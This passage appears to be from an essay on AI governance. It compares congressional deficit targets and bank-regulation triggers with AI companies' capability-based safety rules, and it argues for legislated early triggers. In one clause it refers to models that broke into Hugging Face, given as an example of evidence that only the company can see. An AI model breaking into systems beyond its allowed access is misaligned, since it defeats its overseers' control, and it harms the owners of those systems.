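Congress abandoned its deficit targets even though anyone could look up the deficit. A visible breach does at least force people to abandon a rule openly. When only the company can see the evidence, as with the models that broke into Hugging Face, outsiders can't tell whether it has kept the rule.

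Whether the trigger comes early or late mostly affects how much good the rule does. Bank regulators followed a rule whose trigger came too late. AI companies have partly avoided that problem by acting when they could not rule out a capability, but this also leaves more to their own judgement. A legislature that wanted a rule to be followed and to take effect early would have to control the wording itself, as Congress does for banks, and have the first obligations begin when a capability cannot be ruled out.
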